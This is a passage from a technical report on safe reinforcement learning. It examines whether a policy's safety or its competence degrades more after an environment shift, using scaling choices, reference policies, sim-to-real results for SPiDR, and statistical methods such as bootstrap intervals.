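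Some researchers choose the price by trial instead. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The upper limit for each environment is the largest multiplier up to which average return stays above 75% of its level with no penalty. On the CarGoal task, no tested multiplier met this requirement, so the researchers used the smallest, 0.3. This is a practical way to keep training from collapsing, but using it to compare the two losses would be circular, because the price depends on how much return the researcher is willing to lose.

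Even when estimated perfectly, the multiplier λ measures how much return the agent could gain by being less safe, not how much harm it causes. If a robot can't increase its return by hitting people, λ is zero no matter how badly it hurts them.

### A ratio of percentages

Another approach avoids stating a price and reports how much safety an algorithm gains for each unit of reward it gives up. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use such a ratio to evaluate SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns from human demonstrations and never observes the costs. They compare each algorithm with SAC, which ignores safety:

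ratio = percentage fall in cost / percentage fall in return.

A higher ratio means a better trade-off. The table gives some of their results on three simulated tasks, with 40 demonstrations per task.

| Task (SAC's return and cost) | Algorithm | Return | Fall in return | Cost | Fall in cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle2 (58.81 and 392.20) | SafeQIL | 27.06 | 54.0% | 29.28 | 92.5% | 1.71 |
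| | VICRL | 26.29 | 55.3% | 5.49 | 98.6% | 1.78 |
| CarPush2 (1.50 and 245.36) | SafeQIL | −0.62 | 141.3% | 57.20 | 76.7% | 0.54 |
| | VICRL | −9.05 | 703.3% | 55.80 | 77.3% | 0.11 |
| | SAC-GAIL | 0.76 | 49.3% | 87.97 | 64.1% | 1.30 |
| PointGoal1 (27.47 and 49.15) | SafeQIL | 5.27 | 80.8% | 34.22 | 30.4% | 0.38 |
| | ICRL | 23.21 | 15.5% | 62.60 | −27.4% | N/A |

A fall of 703% in return is possible because SAC's return on CarPush2 was only 1.50, so small absolute losses become large percentages. This doesn't affect the order of the algorithms on a single task. The ratio is the cost avoided per point of return lost, multiplied by SAC's return and divided by SAC's cost, both of which are the same for every algorithm. Adding a constant to the rewards therefore leaves the order unchanged, as long as SAC's return stays positive.

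The size of the ratio does change. If the designer of CarPush2 added a constant reward worth 10 points per episode, SafeQIL's ratio there would rise from 0.54 to about 4.2. Comparing ratios between tasks, or checking whether one is above 1, is therefore meaningful only if zero return is a meaningful baseline. In raw units, SafeQIL gave up about 1.5 points of return for each unit of cost avoided on PointGoal1 and about 0.01 on CarPush2.

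The ratio has no useful value in several cases. Papadopoulos and Vouros mark it not applicable when an algorithm has a higher cost than SAC, as ICRL does on PointGoal1. It is undefined when return doesn't change, because the denominator is zero. If an algorithm lowers cost and raises return, the ratio is negative, so the best kind of outcome scores below every ordinary trade-off. An algorithm that cut cost by 1% and return by 0.1% would score 10, far above any result in the table, despite being almost as unsafe as SAC.

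A policy that has failed at its task can also have a high ratio. With four times as many demonstrations on PointGoal1, a second configuration of ICRL had a ratio of 0.69 and a return of −7.08. SafeQIL had a lower ratio, 0.52, but a return of 11.30, although its cost was also much higher (34.14 against 6.64).

Papadopoulos and Vouros calculate a second version of the ratio that penalises unstable training by adding one standard deviation to each cost and subtracting one from each return. On a fourth task, CarButton1, SAC-GAIL is ahead of SafeQIL by 0.68 to 0.64 on the ordinary ratio but behind by 0.34 to 0.39 on the second. With eight times as many demonstrations on PointGoal1, all five algorithms fail the test for a valid ratio.

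If the published rule were applied to a change of environment, nearly every result would be "not applicable", because cost usually rises. A researcher could instead divide the percentage rise in cost by the percentage fall in return, but this ratio is another form of the percentage comparison at the beginning of the report, and it depends just as much on where the zero point of reward is set.

### Should safety have a price?

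Many people would object to pricing violations at all, on the grounds that a designer imposes a constraint because no amount of reward would make up for breaking it. A designer willing to trade safety for performance could have added a penalty to the reward instead. Any finite price permits some violation in exchange for a large enough gain, as the four-legged robot's score of 700 shows.

Calian and colleagues accept this for hard constraints, which a solution must satisfy. They designed MetaL for soft constraints, where a violation is undesirable but not catastrophic. In one of their examples, a machine that exceeds its energy limit is wasteful but still does its job. They add that people often set thresholds wrongly, and a limit that no policy can meet gives no guidance about which failing policy is best.

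*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* lists reasons for constraints that range from monetary costs to the immediate physical safety of users and operators, and says that small violations may be acceptable in practice for a large improvement in return. This trade is reasonable when a violation only uses energy or causes wear. The constraints in the tasks of Mankowitz and colleagues are of this kind, because they are meant to stop a robot from damaging itself, and the damage can be valued at the price of repairs. The trade is much less reasonable when an unsafe step means hitting a pedestrian.

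Still, the objection is about which policies are acceptable, while the claim that safety degraded more than competence compares the sizes of two changes. Someone who rejects all trade-offs can say, without using a price, that a policy met its limit before the move and broke it afterwards. But they need a price to say that cost rose more than return fell, because the two changes have different units.

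Treating the price as infinite doesn't fix the comparison, because any overshoot, however small, would then outweigh any loss of return. A robot that went from 20 unsafe steps to 21 and lost all its ability to do the task would count as having degraded more in safety. The same would be true of every other policy that crossed its limit, so the comparison wouldn't measure how much either quantity had changed.

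A researcher who doesn't want to choose a price for other people can publish the break-even price instead, which in the running example is 20 points of reward per unsafe step. Readers who accept the same measurements can still disagree about whether safety degraded more than reward. Those who think an unsafe step is worse than losing 20 points will conclude that it did, and those who think it is less bad will conclude the opposite.

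## Is the policy worse, or is the new environment harder?

In the running example, the robot's return falls by 200 points and its unsafe steps rise by 10 when it moves to a new environment. Converting unsafe steps into points of return puts the two changes on one scale, but it doesn't show whether a better policy could have avoided them. A before-and-after difference combines the policy's mistakes with the difficulty of the environment. Perhaps no policy can earn 800 points if the new robot has weaker motors, and even an ideal policy may hit some obstacles at a site that has more of them.

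To separate these two explanations, a researcher can train more policies in the shifted environment and use the best as references. The frozen policy has a return R1 of 600 and a cost C1 of 30 there. Let R* be the highest return any policy can earn in that environment at a cost of 30 or less, and let C* be the lowest cost at which any policy can earn 600 or more. The avoidable losses are then R* − R1 and C1 − C*. Neither can be negative, because the frozen policy is one of the candidates. In the original environment both were zero, assuming the same available policies as in the Lagrange multiplier example.

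The two gaps still have different units, so each needs a reference range:

return: (R* − R1) / (R* − R_idle)

cost: (C1 − C*) / (C_ref − C*).

Here R_idle is the return of a robot that does nothing, and C_ref is the cost of an agent trained in the shifted environment without regard to cost. Suppose R_idle is 0 and C_ref is 132. The table gives two invented explanations for the same measurements.

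| | Weaker motors | Unfamiliar obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after change | Return −200, cost +10 | Return −200, cost +10 |
| Highest return, R* | 610 | 790 |
| Lowest cost, C* | 12 | 22 |
| Avoidable loss of return | 10 (2% of the range) | 190 (24%) |
| Avoidable cost | 18 (15% of the range) | 8 (7%) |

With weaker motors, the robot could have earned little more reward, but it could have avoided more than half of its unsafe steps, so the policy failed mainly on safety. With unfamiliar obstacles, it failed mainly on competence. Both conclusions hold if each unsafe step counts as much as losing between about 0.6 and 24 points of reward. The changes in reward and unsafe steps after the move are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two under any weighting.

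Comparing with a reference policy corrects for the new environment's difficulty, but reward and safety violations are still measured in different units. The ranges in the table imply exchange rates of about 5 and 7 points of reward per unsafe step. Someone who set the rate at 50 would conclude that safety was the larger failure in both cases.

### Choosing the reference policy

The lowest cost has to be defined for a given return, because a robot that stands still often incurs no cost, and almost any useful policy looks unsafe by comparison.

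Theoretical papers usually use different references. They compare return with that of the best policy that meets the cost threshold, calling the shortfall regret, and compare cost with the threshold itself. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) does this and describes it as consistent with earlier work. Its stricter measure of violation adds up only the amounts above the threshold, so a very safe episode can't offset an unsafe one.

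Of these two measures, only regret adjusts for a harder environment. It compares the policy with the best safe policy, which also earns less there, whereas violation is measured against a fixed threshold. If the new environment makes it harder both to earn reward and to stay safe, a study using both measures could therefore report a loss of safety but no loss of competence. Regret can also be negative, since a policy that breaks the constraint may earn more than any policy that obeys it.

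Even a fair reference policy has an advantage, because it learned in the environment where the researcher tests it. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove that a single policy can't always match it. Suppose that in some situation action A is worth 10 points more than action B in one environment and 10 points less in another. If a policy can't tell the environments apart and chooses A with probability p, it loses 10(1 − p) points in the first and 10p in the second. The larger of these losses is at least 5, however much data the policy trained on. Only a policy that can identify its environment can therefore avoid some of the "avoidable" loss.

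Researchers can't find the true best policy for a complex task, only the best their algorithms produce, so the measured gap may be too small. Training a reference policy on a real robot may also be dangerous. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes an algorithm called SOOPER that may avoid this danger. It starts from a cautious policy trained in simulation and keeps learning after the move. In simulated tests, it reached near-optimal return without breaking the constraint while it learned.

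### SPiDR in simulation and on two robots

SOOPER's cautious starting policies come from SPiDR, a training method for moving policies from a simulator to a real robot. Like domain randomisation, SPiDR varies the simulator during training. At each step, it also runs several simulators with different physical settings to predict the next state, and adds a penalty to the cost in proportion to how much the predictions differ. This teaches the policy to avoid situations where the simulators are unreliable.

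As, Qu and colleagues (2025) first tested their method, SPiDR, on six simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. In five of the tasks, the test environment varied a physical property that stayed fixed in training, such as the length of a walker's torso. In the sixth, a race-car policy was trained in a simulator that ignored the forces between tyre and road, then tested in one that included them. SPiDR met the constraint on all six tasks, whereas ordinary domain randomisation and training in a single simulator met it on none.

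The study divides return by the optimal performance in the test environment and cost by the threshold, so only the return score adjusts for a harder environment. A policy that did as well as possible on both would score 1 for return, but its cost score could be well above 1 if the environment made violations unavoidable. It is also unclear from the paper whether the optimal performance has to respect the constraint. If it doesn't, a safe policy may score below 1 for return only because it obeys the limit.

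On this scale, SPiDR's return was competitive with the optimum on four tasks, including the race car. RAMU, the robust method of Queeney and Benosman, had about the same return as SPiDR on the four walking and balancing tasks. On the race car, RAMU's return was much lower, and only SPiDR met the constraint.

The team then ran policies trained only in simulation on two real robots. In five trials, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving a marked area. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes counted for more. In ten trials, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 for each step on which any joint came too close to its limit. Every policy received the same sequence of commands.

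| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, cost in simulation | Within the threshold | Within the threshold |
| Domain randomisation, cost on the robot | Far above the threshold | Far above the threshold |
| SPiDR, cost on the robot | Within the threshold | Within the threshold |
| Return on the robot | Higher with SPiDR | Fell by a similar amount with both methods |

The paper plots the robots' returns and costs without stating their values, so a percentage comparison would require estimating them from a chart. The figures it states for the Go1 are for a different comparison, between RAMU and SPiDR. RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling.

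Even without exact values, SPiDR can serve as a reference policy. It kept both robots within the threshold, so the violations under domain randomisation were at least partly avoidable. On the race car, SPiDR also earned a higher return, because the policy trained with domain randomisation often drove past the target. That loss of return was therefore avoidable too.

The Go1 result is harder to interpret. The two policies may have lost about the same amount of return because both faced the same physical difficulty, such as motors that respond more slowly than the simulated ones. But they were also trained in similar simulators and could share a weakness. A policy trained on the real robot would help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

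The results also depend on how strongly SPiDR penalises disagreement. The recommended procedure starts with a large penalty, then lowers it on the real robot until the cost is close to the threshold. The first run can be safe without any real-world data, but later improvements in return rely on real-world data, which a strictly frozen policy cannot use.

### When return rises after the move

Han and Feng retested SPiDR in their own simulations, with a different training algorithm. Their own method estimates the properties of the new environment from experience and acts more cautiously while that estimate is poor. On PointGoal2, one of Safety Gym's goal-reaching tasks, they set the threshold at 10 and evaluated each method in 64 new environments.

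| Method | Return, training → new environments | Cost, training → new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng's method | 35.17 → 49.59 | 9.46 → 8.86 |
| Single simulator | 92.98 → 91.43 | 9.70 → 29.62 |
| Domain randomisation | 61.20 → 83.17 | 9.63 → 35.92 |
| SPiDR | 35.45 → 43.44 | 9.95 → 11.20 |
| Adversarial training | 30.20 → 12.90 | 9.76 → 24.07 |

In the new environments, domain randomisation did worse than the single-simulator policy on both measures. Its return was 8 points lower and its cost was 6 units higher, although the gap in return is smaller than the variation between runs (±10.79 for domain randomisation and ±7.25 for the single simulator). Before-and-after differences alone would suggest that domain randomisation became more competent but much less safe, because its return rose by 22 points while its cost nearly quadrupled.

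Using regret leads to a third answer. Han and Feng's method was the only one that met the threshold in the new environments, and its return was 49.59. Relative to that return, domain randomisation has a regret of about −34, so it appears to perform better, but it got the higher return by exceeding the threshold.

The comparison includes only five candidates, and none of the others earned as much as the policy from the single simulator, so that policy has no avoidable loss even though its cost tripled. A policy trained directly in the new environments might have earned 91 points at a much lower cost. SPiDR's result is a little weaker here than in the original study, since its average cost of 11.20 is slightly above the threshold.

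### The same bound applies to cost and return

The theory behind SPiDR limits how far real cost can exceed simulated cost. Let C_sim be the policy's average cost across the simulators and C_real its cost in reality. Then

C_real ≤ C_sim + γ/(1 − γ) × L_C × D.

Here γ is the discount factor, and D is the simulators' error, measured as the average distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state over the situations that the policy meets in simulation. This distance is the smallest average movement that would turn one distribution into the other. L_C is the most that expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

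An example from As and colleagues makes the proof easy to follow. A robot starts in a neutral state and makes one choice, then stays forever in one of two states that are one unit apart. The first gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the second gives neither. With particular values for their general case, action A leads to the rewarding state with probability 0.6 in every simulator and 0.7 in reality. Action B leads there with probability 0.5 in every simulator and 0.6 in reality.

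If γ is 0.99, the rewarding state has a future cost of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The robot reaches it one step after the start, so action A has a total cost of 0.99 × 0.6 × 100 = 59.4 in simulation and 0.99 × 0.7 × 100 = 69.3 in reality. The proof accounts for the difference in three steps.

1. The difference in total cost equals γ/(1 − γ), here 99, times the average difference in expected future cost after a single step. Only the starting step differs, by (0.7 − 0.6) × 100 = 10. That step has a weight of 1 − γ, or 0.01, in the average, so the total difference is 99 × 0.01 × 10 = 9.9.
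2. At each step, the difference in expected future cost is at most L_C times the distance between the predicted and real next states. Here L_C is 100 and the distance is 0.1, because a probability of 0.1 has to move by one unit, so the limit is again 10.
3. Averaging the distances gives D = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the bound allows a rise of 99 × 100 × 0.001 = 9.9, exactly the rise that occurs.

Nothing in these steps requires the quantity to be a cost. Replacing future cost with future reward gives

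R_real ≥ R_sim − γ/(1 − γ) × L_R × D,

where L_R is the sensitivity of future reward to the state. The policy visits the same situations and the simulators make the same errors, so γ and D are unchanged. As and colleagues don't state this bound, but their assumptions already include a finite L_R.

The largest possible rise in cost divided by the largest possible fall in return is therefore L_C/L_R. This ratio is in units of cost per point of reward, so comparing L_C with L_R requires the same choice of scale as comparing the changes themselves. The bounds alone can't show that safety must degrade more than return.

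One sensitivity might still be much larger than the other on a reasonable scale, and which one is larger depends on the task. A robot passing close to a hazard may incur a large cost if it drifts by a centimetre, with almost no effect on its reward. But a walking robot that loses its balance may earn no further reward, so return can be just as sensitive as cost.

Both bounds also allow either a rise or a fall, because the proof limits only the size of the difference. In the example, reward equals cost, so L_C and L_R are equal and both totals rise by 9.9. The rise in cost counts as a loss of safety and the rise in return as a gain in competence.

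The example also shows how training can favour such errors. With a threshold of 59.4, domain randomisation chooses action A because it earns more than B and appears to be just within the threshold. A actually violates the threshold, while B would have met it exactly.

SPiDR prevents this by training with a cost that includes the error term from the bound, using the simulators' worst error in each situation. If that total stays within the threshold, the real cost does too. The true error is unknown, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead, which works only if the real environment is reasonably close to the simulated ones. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) therefore describes the guarantee as relative to the assumed uncertainty set, the range of environments the designer considered possible.

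The guarantee covers only cost. The caution that keeps cost within the threshold may reduce return, and the theorem doesn't limit that loss. A policy trained this way could easily lose more competence than safety, because its designers chose to protect safety.

### When no policy meets the threshold

SPiDR showed that a safe policy existed for each robot, but a new environment can make a threshold impossible to meet. For example, a new patient's glucose might vary so much that no dosing rule could keep it within range for the required time.

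Suppose no policy in the running example can achieve a cost below 26, even by standing still. The frozen policy exceeds the threshold of 20 by 10 unsafe steps, of which 6 are unavoidable and 4 are avoidable at some loss of return. A researcher assessing the training method needs to know the avoidable part, because the total includes 6 steps that no policy could avoid. The total matters too, because someone deciding whether to switch the robot on needs to know how far it exceeds the designer's safety threshold.

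Regret is undefined in this case because no safe policy exists for comparison. A researcher can still choose a reference, such as the highest return among policies with a cost of 26, or among those within a looser threshold of 30. The choice matters because a policy that always minimises cost may earn almost nothing. The report should keep the original threshold alongside any looser one, because otherwise a harder environment would automatically get a more lenient standard.

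It is hard to establish that no safe policy exists, because a failed training run may mean only that the algorithm is weak. On the race car, As and colleagues also tried ordinary training with a threshold of zero, hoping the extra strictness would carry over to the real car. The algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint there, although SPiDR had found one that met the real threshold.

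Their guarantee assumes that some policy satisfies the penalised constraint. If none does, they say a solution requires a better simulator or safe learning in the real environment. Either could help when the penalty is too pessimistic and rules out safe policies, but not when the real environment has no safe policy.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) makes a stronger assumption for its main result, that the optimal policy has some slack below every limit. Without that slack, it guarantees only that the violation stays within a small tolerance. The tolerance allows for a policy that sits exactly on the limit, but some policy must still be able to meet the limits.

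### When the cost function itself changes

A threshold can also become impossible to meet because the definition of an unsafe step changes, even if the robot and its surroundings behave as before. For instance, a warehouse might close an aisle to robots. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) studies this kind of change in a simulated maze. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 at each step. Each step inside marked cells incurs a cost of 1, and the cost threshold is 5.

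The agent first learned a layout in which the marked cells formed a diamond. The new layouts either replaced the diamond with a large square or inverted it, so that nearly all the safe cells became unsafe and the unsafe ones became safe. The method learns two things separately: where the agent is likely to go, and the reward and cost of being there. After a change, it can therefore relearn the costs without relearning how the agent moves. The agent found workable routes in both new layouts.

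Girstl and colleagues present these results mainly as maps of the agent's paths. They argue that comparing rewards would not be meaningful, because a new cost function can make the task harder or easier by any amount. For example, if the shortest safe route grows from 30 steps to 50, the return of an agent that always takes it falls from about 0.70 to 0.50, even though the agent has lost no skill.

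If only the cost function changes, a frozen policy follows the same routes and earns the same average return as before, even if its cost rises from 0 to 20. An experiment of this kind can only find a loss of safety, so it provides no evidence about whether safety or competence is more fragile.

The researchers also report a safe-goal rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within the cost threshold. This combines competence and safety without having to weight one against the other. They introduce the measure by saying that goal counts, unlike rewards, stay comparable when the environment changes. But in an appendix they warn that safe-goal rates can't be compared directly between layouts, because the safe area differs. For example, if marked cells block every route to the goal, the highest possible rate is zero.

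The two statements are consistent if the first refers to reaching the goal, whether safely or not. Marked cells don't block the agent, so moving them doesn't change the highest possible goal rate. But the highest possible safe-goal rate can fall, particularly in the square layout, where only a narrow line of safe cells remains at the top and bottom and the agent's step length varies at random.

A reference policy would show how much of a drop in performance was avoidable. Suppose the agent's safe-goal rate drops from 60% to 30%, while the best achievable rate drops from 90% to 35%. The agent reached 67% of the best achievable rate before the change and 86% afterwards, so it came closer to the best achievable rate even though its own rate halved. If the best achievable rate is zero, every policy scores zero and the ratio is undefined.

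## Which comparisons hold whatever scale is chosen?

If return falls and cost rises, a researcher can always make either change the larger one by choosing the scale, so the measurements alone don't determine whether safety or competence degraded more. But if only one gets worse, that one degraded more on every scale that preserves the order of values.

### A proof that scales can reverse the order

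Let f be any increasing scale for return and g any increasing scale for cost, so that a higher return always gets a higher score on f, and a higher cost a higher score on g. The loss of competence is then f(R0) − f(R1), and the loss of safety is g(C1) − g(C0).

Suppose that R1 is below R0 and C1 is above C0. Choose any two positive numbers a and b, and define

f(R) = aR / (R0 − R1) and g(C) = bC / (C1 − C0).

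Both denominators are positive, so both scales are increasing. Substituting the values before and after the move gives a loss of competence of exactly a and a loss of safety of b. Since a and b can be any positive numbers, the researcher can choose them to make either loss larger than the other.

In the running example, dividing return by 200 gives a loss of competence of 1. Dividing cost by 5 gives a loss of safety of 2, and dividing it by 20 gives a loss of 0.5.

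These scales differ only in their units. Even if both must run from 0 to 1 over the possible range, which is 0 to 1,000 for each quantity, the choice of scale can still determine which change is larger. With straight-line scales, return changes by 0.2 and cost by 0.01. If cost is instead scored on a curve that rises from 0 to 0.1 over the first 20 unsafe steps, from 0.1 to 0.9 over the next ten, and from 0.9 to 1 over the remaining 970, cost changes by 0.8, which is more than the change in return.

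This scale is less contrived than it may look, because a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is a more extreme version of it that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Fixing the ends of the scales prevents a reversal only in extreme cases. If return falls from 1,000 to 0, for example, its change is 1 on every such scale, and cost can't change by more than that.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

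Psychologists have a closely related problem with interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes a hypothetical experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The probability of a correct answer falls further in one condition, but this does not by itself show that people forget faster there.

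Loftus objects that psychologists care about the quality of the stored memory, which may not be linearly related to the probability of a correct answer. He draws four possible curves relating the two. On two of them, memory quality falls further in the condition where correct answers fall further. On the third it falls equally in both conditions, and on the fourth it falls further in the other condition.

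Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h, so whether the two changes are equal depends on whether they are measured in speed or travel time. The interactions that survive every increasing transformation are those that cross over, for instance because a factor raises the measure in one condition and lowers it in the other. These seem to be uncommon, as Wagenmakers and colleagues found only four among 66 significant interactions in a year's issues of a psychology journal.

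Comparing return with cost is harder than the problem Loftus describes. He uses a single measure, so a linear change of scale multiplies every difference by the same number and can't change which difference is larger. Return and cost have separate scales, so changing the unit of one can change whether the difference in return or the difference in cost is larger.

His argument applies directly when a researcher compares two policies on the same measure. Comparing relative changes amounts to using a logarithmic scale, which is why absolute and relative changes ranked the two glucose controllers differently in the earlier example.

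Some comparisons between policies hold on every increasing scale. In Han and Feng's simulations, the cost of domain randomisation rose from 9.63 to 35.92, while the cost of the single-simulator policy rose from 9.70 to 29.62. Domain randomisation started lower and finished higher, so its cost rose more on any such scale. The starting costs are so close that a repeat of the experiment could swap them, but even then only a scale that was extremely steep between 9.63 and 9.70 would reverse the conclusion. Training every method to the same cost limit makes such comparisons easier, because the policies tend to start at about the same cost.

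### When only one measure gets worse

If return holds or rises while cost rises, safety degrades more than competence for any increasing scales f for return and g for cost. The loss of competence, f(R0) − f(R1), is then zero or negative, and the loss of safety, g(C1) − g(C0), is positive. By the same argument, competence degrades more than safety if return falls while cost holds or falls.

The table applies this rule to Han and Feng's five methods.

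| Method | Change in return | Change in cost | Which degraded more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng's method | +14.42 | −0.60 | Neither got worse |
| Single simulator | −1.55 | +19.92 | Depends on the scale |
| Domain randomisation | +21.97 | +26.29 | Safety, on every scale |
| SPiDR | +7.99 | +1.25 | Safety, on every scale |
| Adversarial training | −17.30 | +14.31 | Depends on the scale |

For two methods, safety degraded more than competence on every scale, and no method showed the reverse on every scale. This doesn't make those two the worst methods. Adversarial training finished with a lower return and a higher cost than SPiDR, one of the two. Whether adversarial training lost more safety or more competence depends on the scale only because its return fell as well.

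The single simulator is a borderline case. Its return fell by 1.55, which is much less than the variation between training runs (±7.25), so its true return may not have fallen. If it didn't, safety degraded more than return on every scale. But Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent. They also warn that small differences are hard to detect when performance is close to its ceiling. On a task so easy that every policy earns nearly the maximum, a study could therefore miss a real fall in return and report that only safety got worse.

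A researcher can estimate the most that return could have fallen instead of trying to prove that it held. Suppose the data are consistent with anything from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 3, and with a rise of 6 to 14 unsafe steps. The case least favourable to the claim that safety degraded more than reward is a loss of 3 points and a rise of 6 unsafe steps. Even then, the claim holds if each unsafe step counts for more than 3/6, or half a point, of reward. Every scaling method considered earlier implies a higher rate than that.

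The rule is guaranteed to hold for averages only if the researcher averages the returns first and applies the scale afterwards. Suppose a policy earned 800 in every episode before the move, and afterwards earns 600 in half of its episodes and 1,000 in the rest. Its average return is unchanged. But if the researcher takes the square root of each episode's return before averaging, the average falls from 28.3 to 28.1.

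A stricter condition, stochastic dominance, covers both orders of calculation. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) define it for comparing algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. One set of scores dominates another if its share of scores above any given level is never smaller than the other's, and is larger for at least one level. If the returns after the move match or dominate those before it, and the costs after the move dominate those before it, safety degrades more than reward on every scale, even one applied to each episode separately. Agarwal and colleagues report that dominance between algorithms is rare on benchmarks with many tasks.

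### Which limit does the policy break first?

When both measures get worse, a researcher can increase the shift in stages and record whether the policy exceeds its cost limit before its return falls below the minimum. In a new version of the running example, the robot's joint friction rises in four steps.

| Increase in friction | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 20 |
| 10% | 770 | 22 |
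| 20% | 730 | 24 |
| 30% | 680 | 27 |
| 40% | 600 | 30 |

With a cost limit of 25 and a minimum return of 650, the policy breaks the cost limit first, at the 30% friction level, and the return limit at the 40% level. This order doesn't depend on the units of return or cost. For any increasing scale f, f(R) is below f(L) exactly when the return R is below its limit L, and the same reasoning applies to cost. The order of the friction levels matters, but their spacing doesn't.

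The order does depend on the limits, which the researcher should therefore fix before the test.

| Minimum return | Cost limit 25 | Cost limit 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | Safety fails first (30%, then 40%) | Both fail at 40% |
| 750 | Competence fails first (20%, then 30%) | Competence fails first (20%, then 40%) |

A test at 35% might break the tie. Results can also reverse from one level to the next, for example if cost exceeds its limit at 20% friction but not at 30%. The researcher should decide in advance whether to count a violation at a single level or only one that persists at higher levels.

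The kind of shift matters as much as the limits. Tomilin and colleagues give each CRAX task three difficulty levels, which mainly vary one parameter, so a researcher could run a frozen policy through them as a graded test. In the low-ceiling task, the height limit drops from 1.30 to 1.15 and then 1.00 metres. Only the cost changes, as in the maze of Girstl and colleagues, so a frozen policy can fail only on safety. In the task of pushing a block to a goal, the goal moves at the harder levels, while only contact with hazards incurs a cost, so a frozen policy would probably lose return first. If a study used just one of these tasks, the choice of task would largely determine whether reward or safety appeared to suffer more.

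### Repeating the comparison over several scales

Many studies have neither graded shifts nor defensible limits. Researchers can still choose a scale before testing, record their reasons and the reference values, and report the result on that scale first. They can then repeat the comparison on every other defensible scale and publish all the results. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis.

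For the original running example, in which return falls from 800 to 600 and cost rises from 20 to 30, eight of the scales discussed so far give the following results. (Dividing by the spread between training runs would be another option, but the example has only one policy.)

| Scale | Loss of return | Rise in cost | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible range | 0.20 | 0.01 | Competence |
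| Safety Gym formulas | 0.22 | 0.10 | Competence |
| Change in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.42 | Competence |
| Percentage rise in shortfall from maximum return, and in unsafe steps | 100% | 50% | Competence |
| Percentage of the starting value | 25% | 50% | Safety |
| Log ratio | 0.29 | 0.41 | Safety |
| DSRL formulas | 0.20 | 0.50 | Safety |
| Percentage of the final value | 33% | 33% | Tie |

Competence degrades more on four of the eight scales and safety on three. These shares depend on which scales the researcher lists, so they are not probabilities. For example, percentages and log ratios are closely related, and leaving one out would reduce safety's share from three in eight to two in seven.

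The loss in safety is larger than the loss in reward only when the researcher measures the rise in cost against 20 and the fall in return against 800 or 1,000.

Some of these scales may not be defensible for a given task. If the zero of reward is arbitrary, a researcher has good reason to exclude both kinds of percentage of return, the log ratio and the Safety Gym formulas, because adding a constant to the reward changes their results. Three of the remaining four scales favour competence, and DSRL favours safety. Here DSRL differs from the share of the possible range only because it divides the rise in cost by 20 instead of 1,000, so readers can focus on which divisor suits the task better.

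Testing many scales also makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence levels mislead when a study makes many comparisons, and suggests corrections such as Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With eight scales, each 95% interval would become a 99.4% interval. Researchers need such a correction if they would announce a result that any one scale supported, but not if they require every scale to agree, because a single scale without a real difference would usually block the claim.

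### Uncertainty in the difference

Agarwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning studies typically train each algorithm only 3 to 10 times per task, and that many report averages without accounting for chance. They recommend bootstrap confidence intervals, which estimate how much a result would vary if researchers repeated the study. The bootstrap draws a random sample from the existing runs, allowing repeats, then recalculates the result, and does this thousands of times.

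To compare safety with competence, the researcher needs an interval for the difference between the two scaled changes:

D = (C1 − C0) / s_C − (R0 − R1) / s_R.

The calculation has four steps.

1. Draw as many training runs as the study has, with repeats allowed. Keep each run's return and cost together, both before and after the move.
2. Draw the test environments in the same way, and use the same draw for every run.
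3. Calculate D from the averages. If s_R or s_C came from the same data, recalculate it too.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values of D.

Published studies already use similar methods to compare algorithms. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) gives each condition the same 350 random seeds, which set the randomness of a training run, and resamples the results in matched sets. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) resamples training runs, then test items within each run, and calculates the difference between two methods each time. When every run faced the same environments, it is better to draw one set of environments for all runs, because an unusually hard environment affects all of them at once. Step 2 is unnecessary if the researcher cares only about the environments tested, such as the four friction levels.

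Separate intervals for return and cost can't replace an interval for D. Suppose scaled cost rises by 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45, and scaled return falls by 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.45. Only the change in cost is statistically significant, because only its interval excludes zero. This doesn't show that only safety degraded, or that safety degraded more than return.

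But the difference between the two changes, D, is only 0.05. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the margin of error for D is √(0.20² + 0.25²), or 0.32, so its interval runs from −0.27 to 0.37. The data are consistent with either change being considerably larger than the other.

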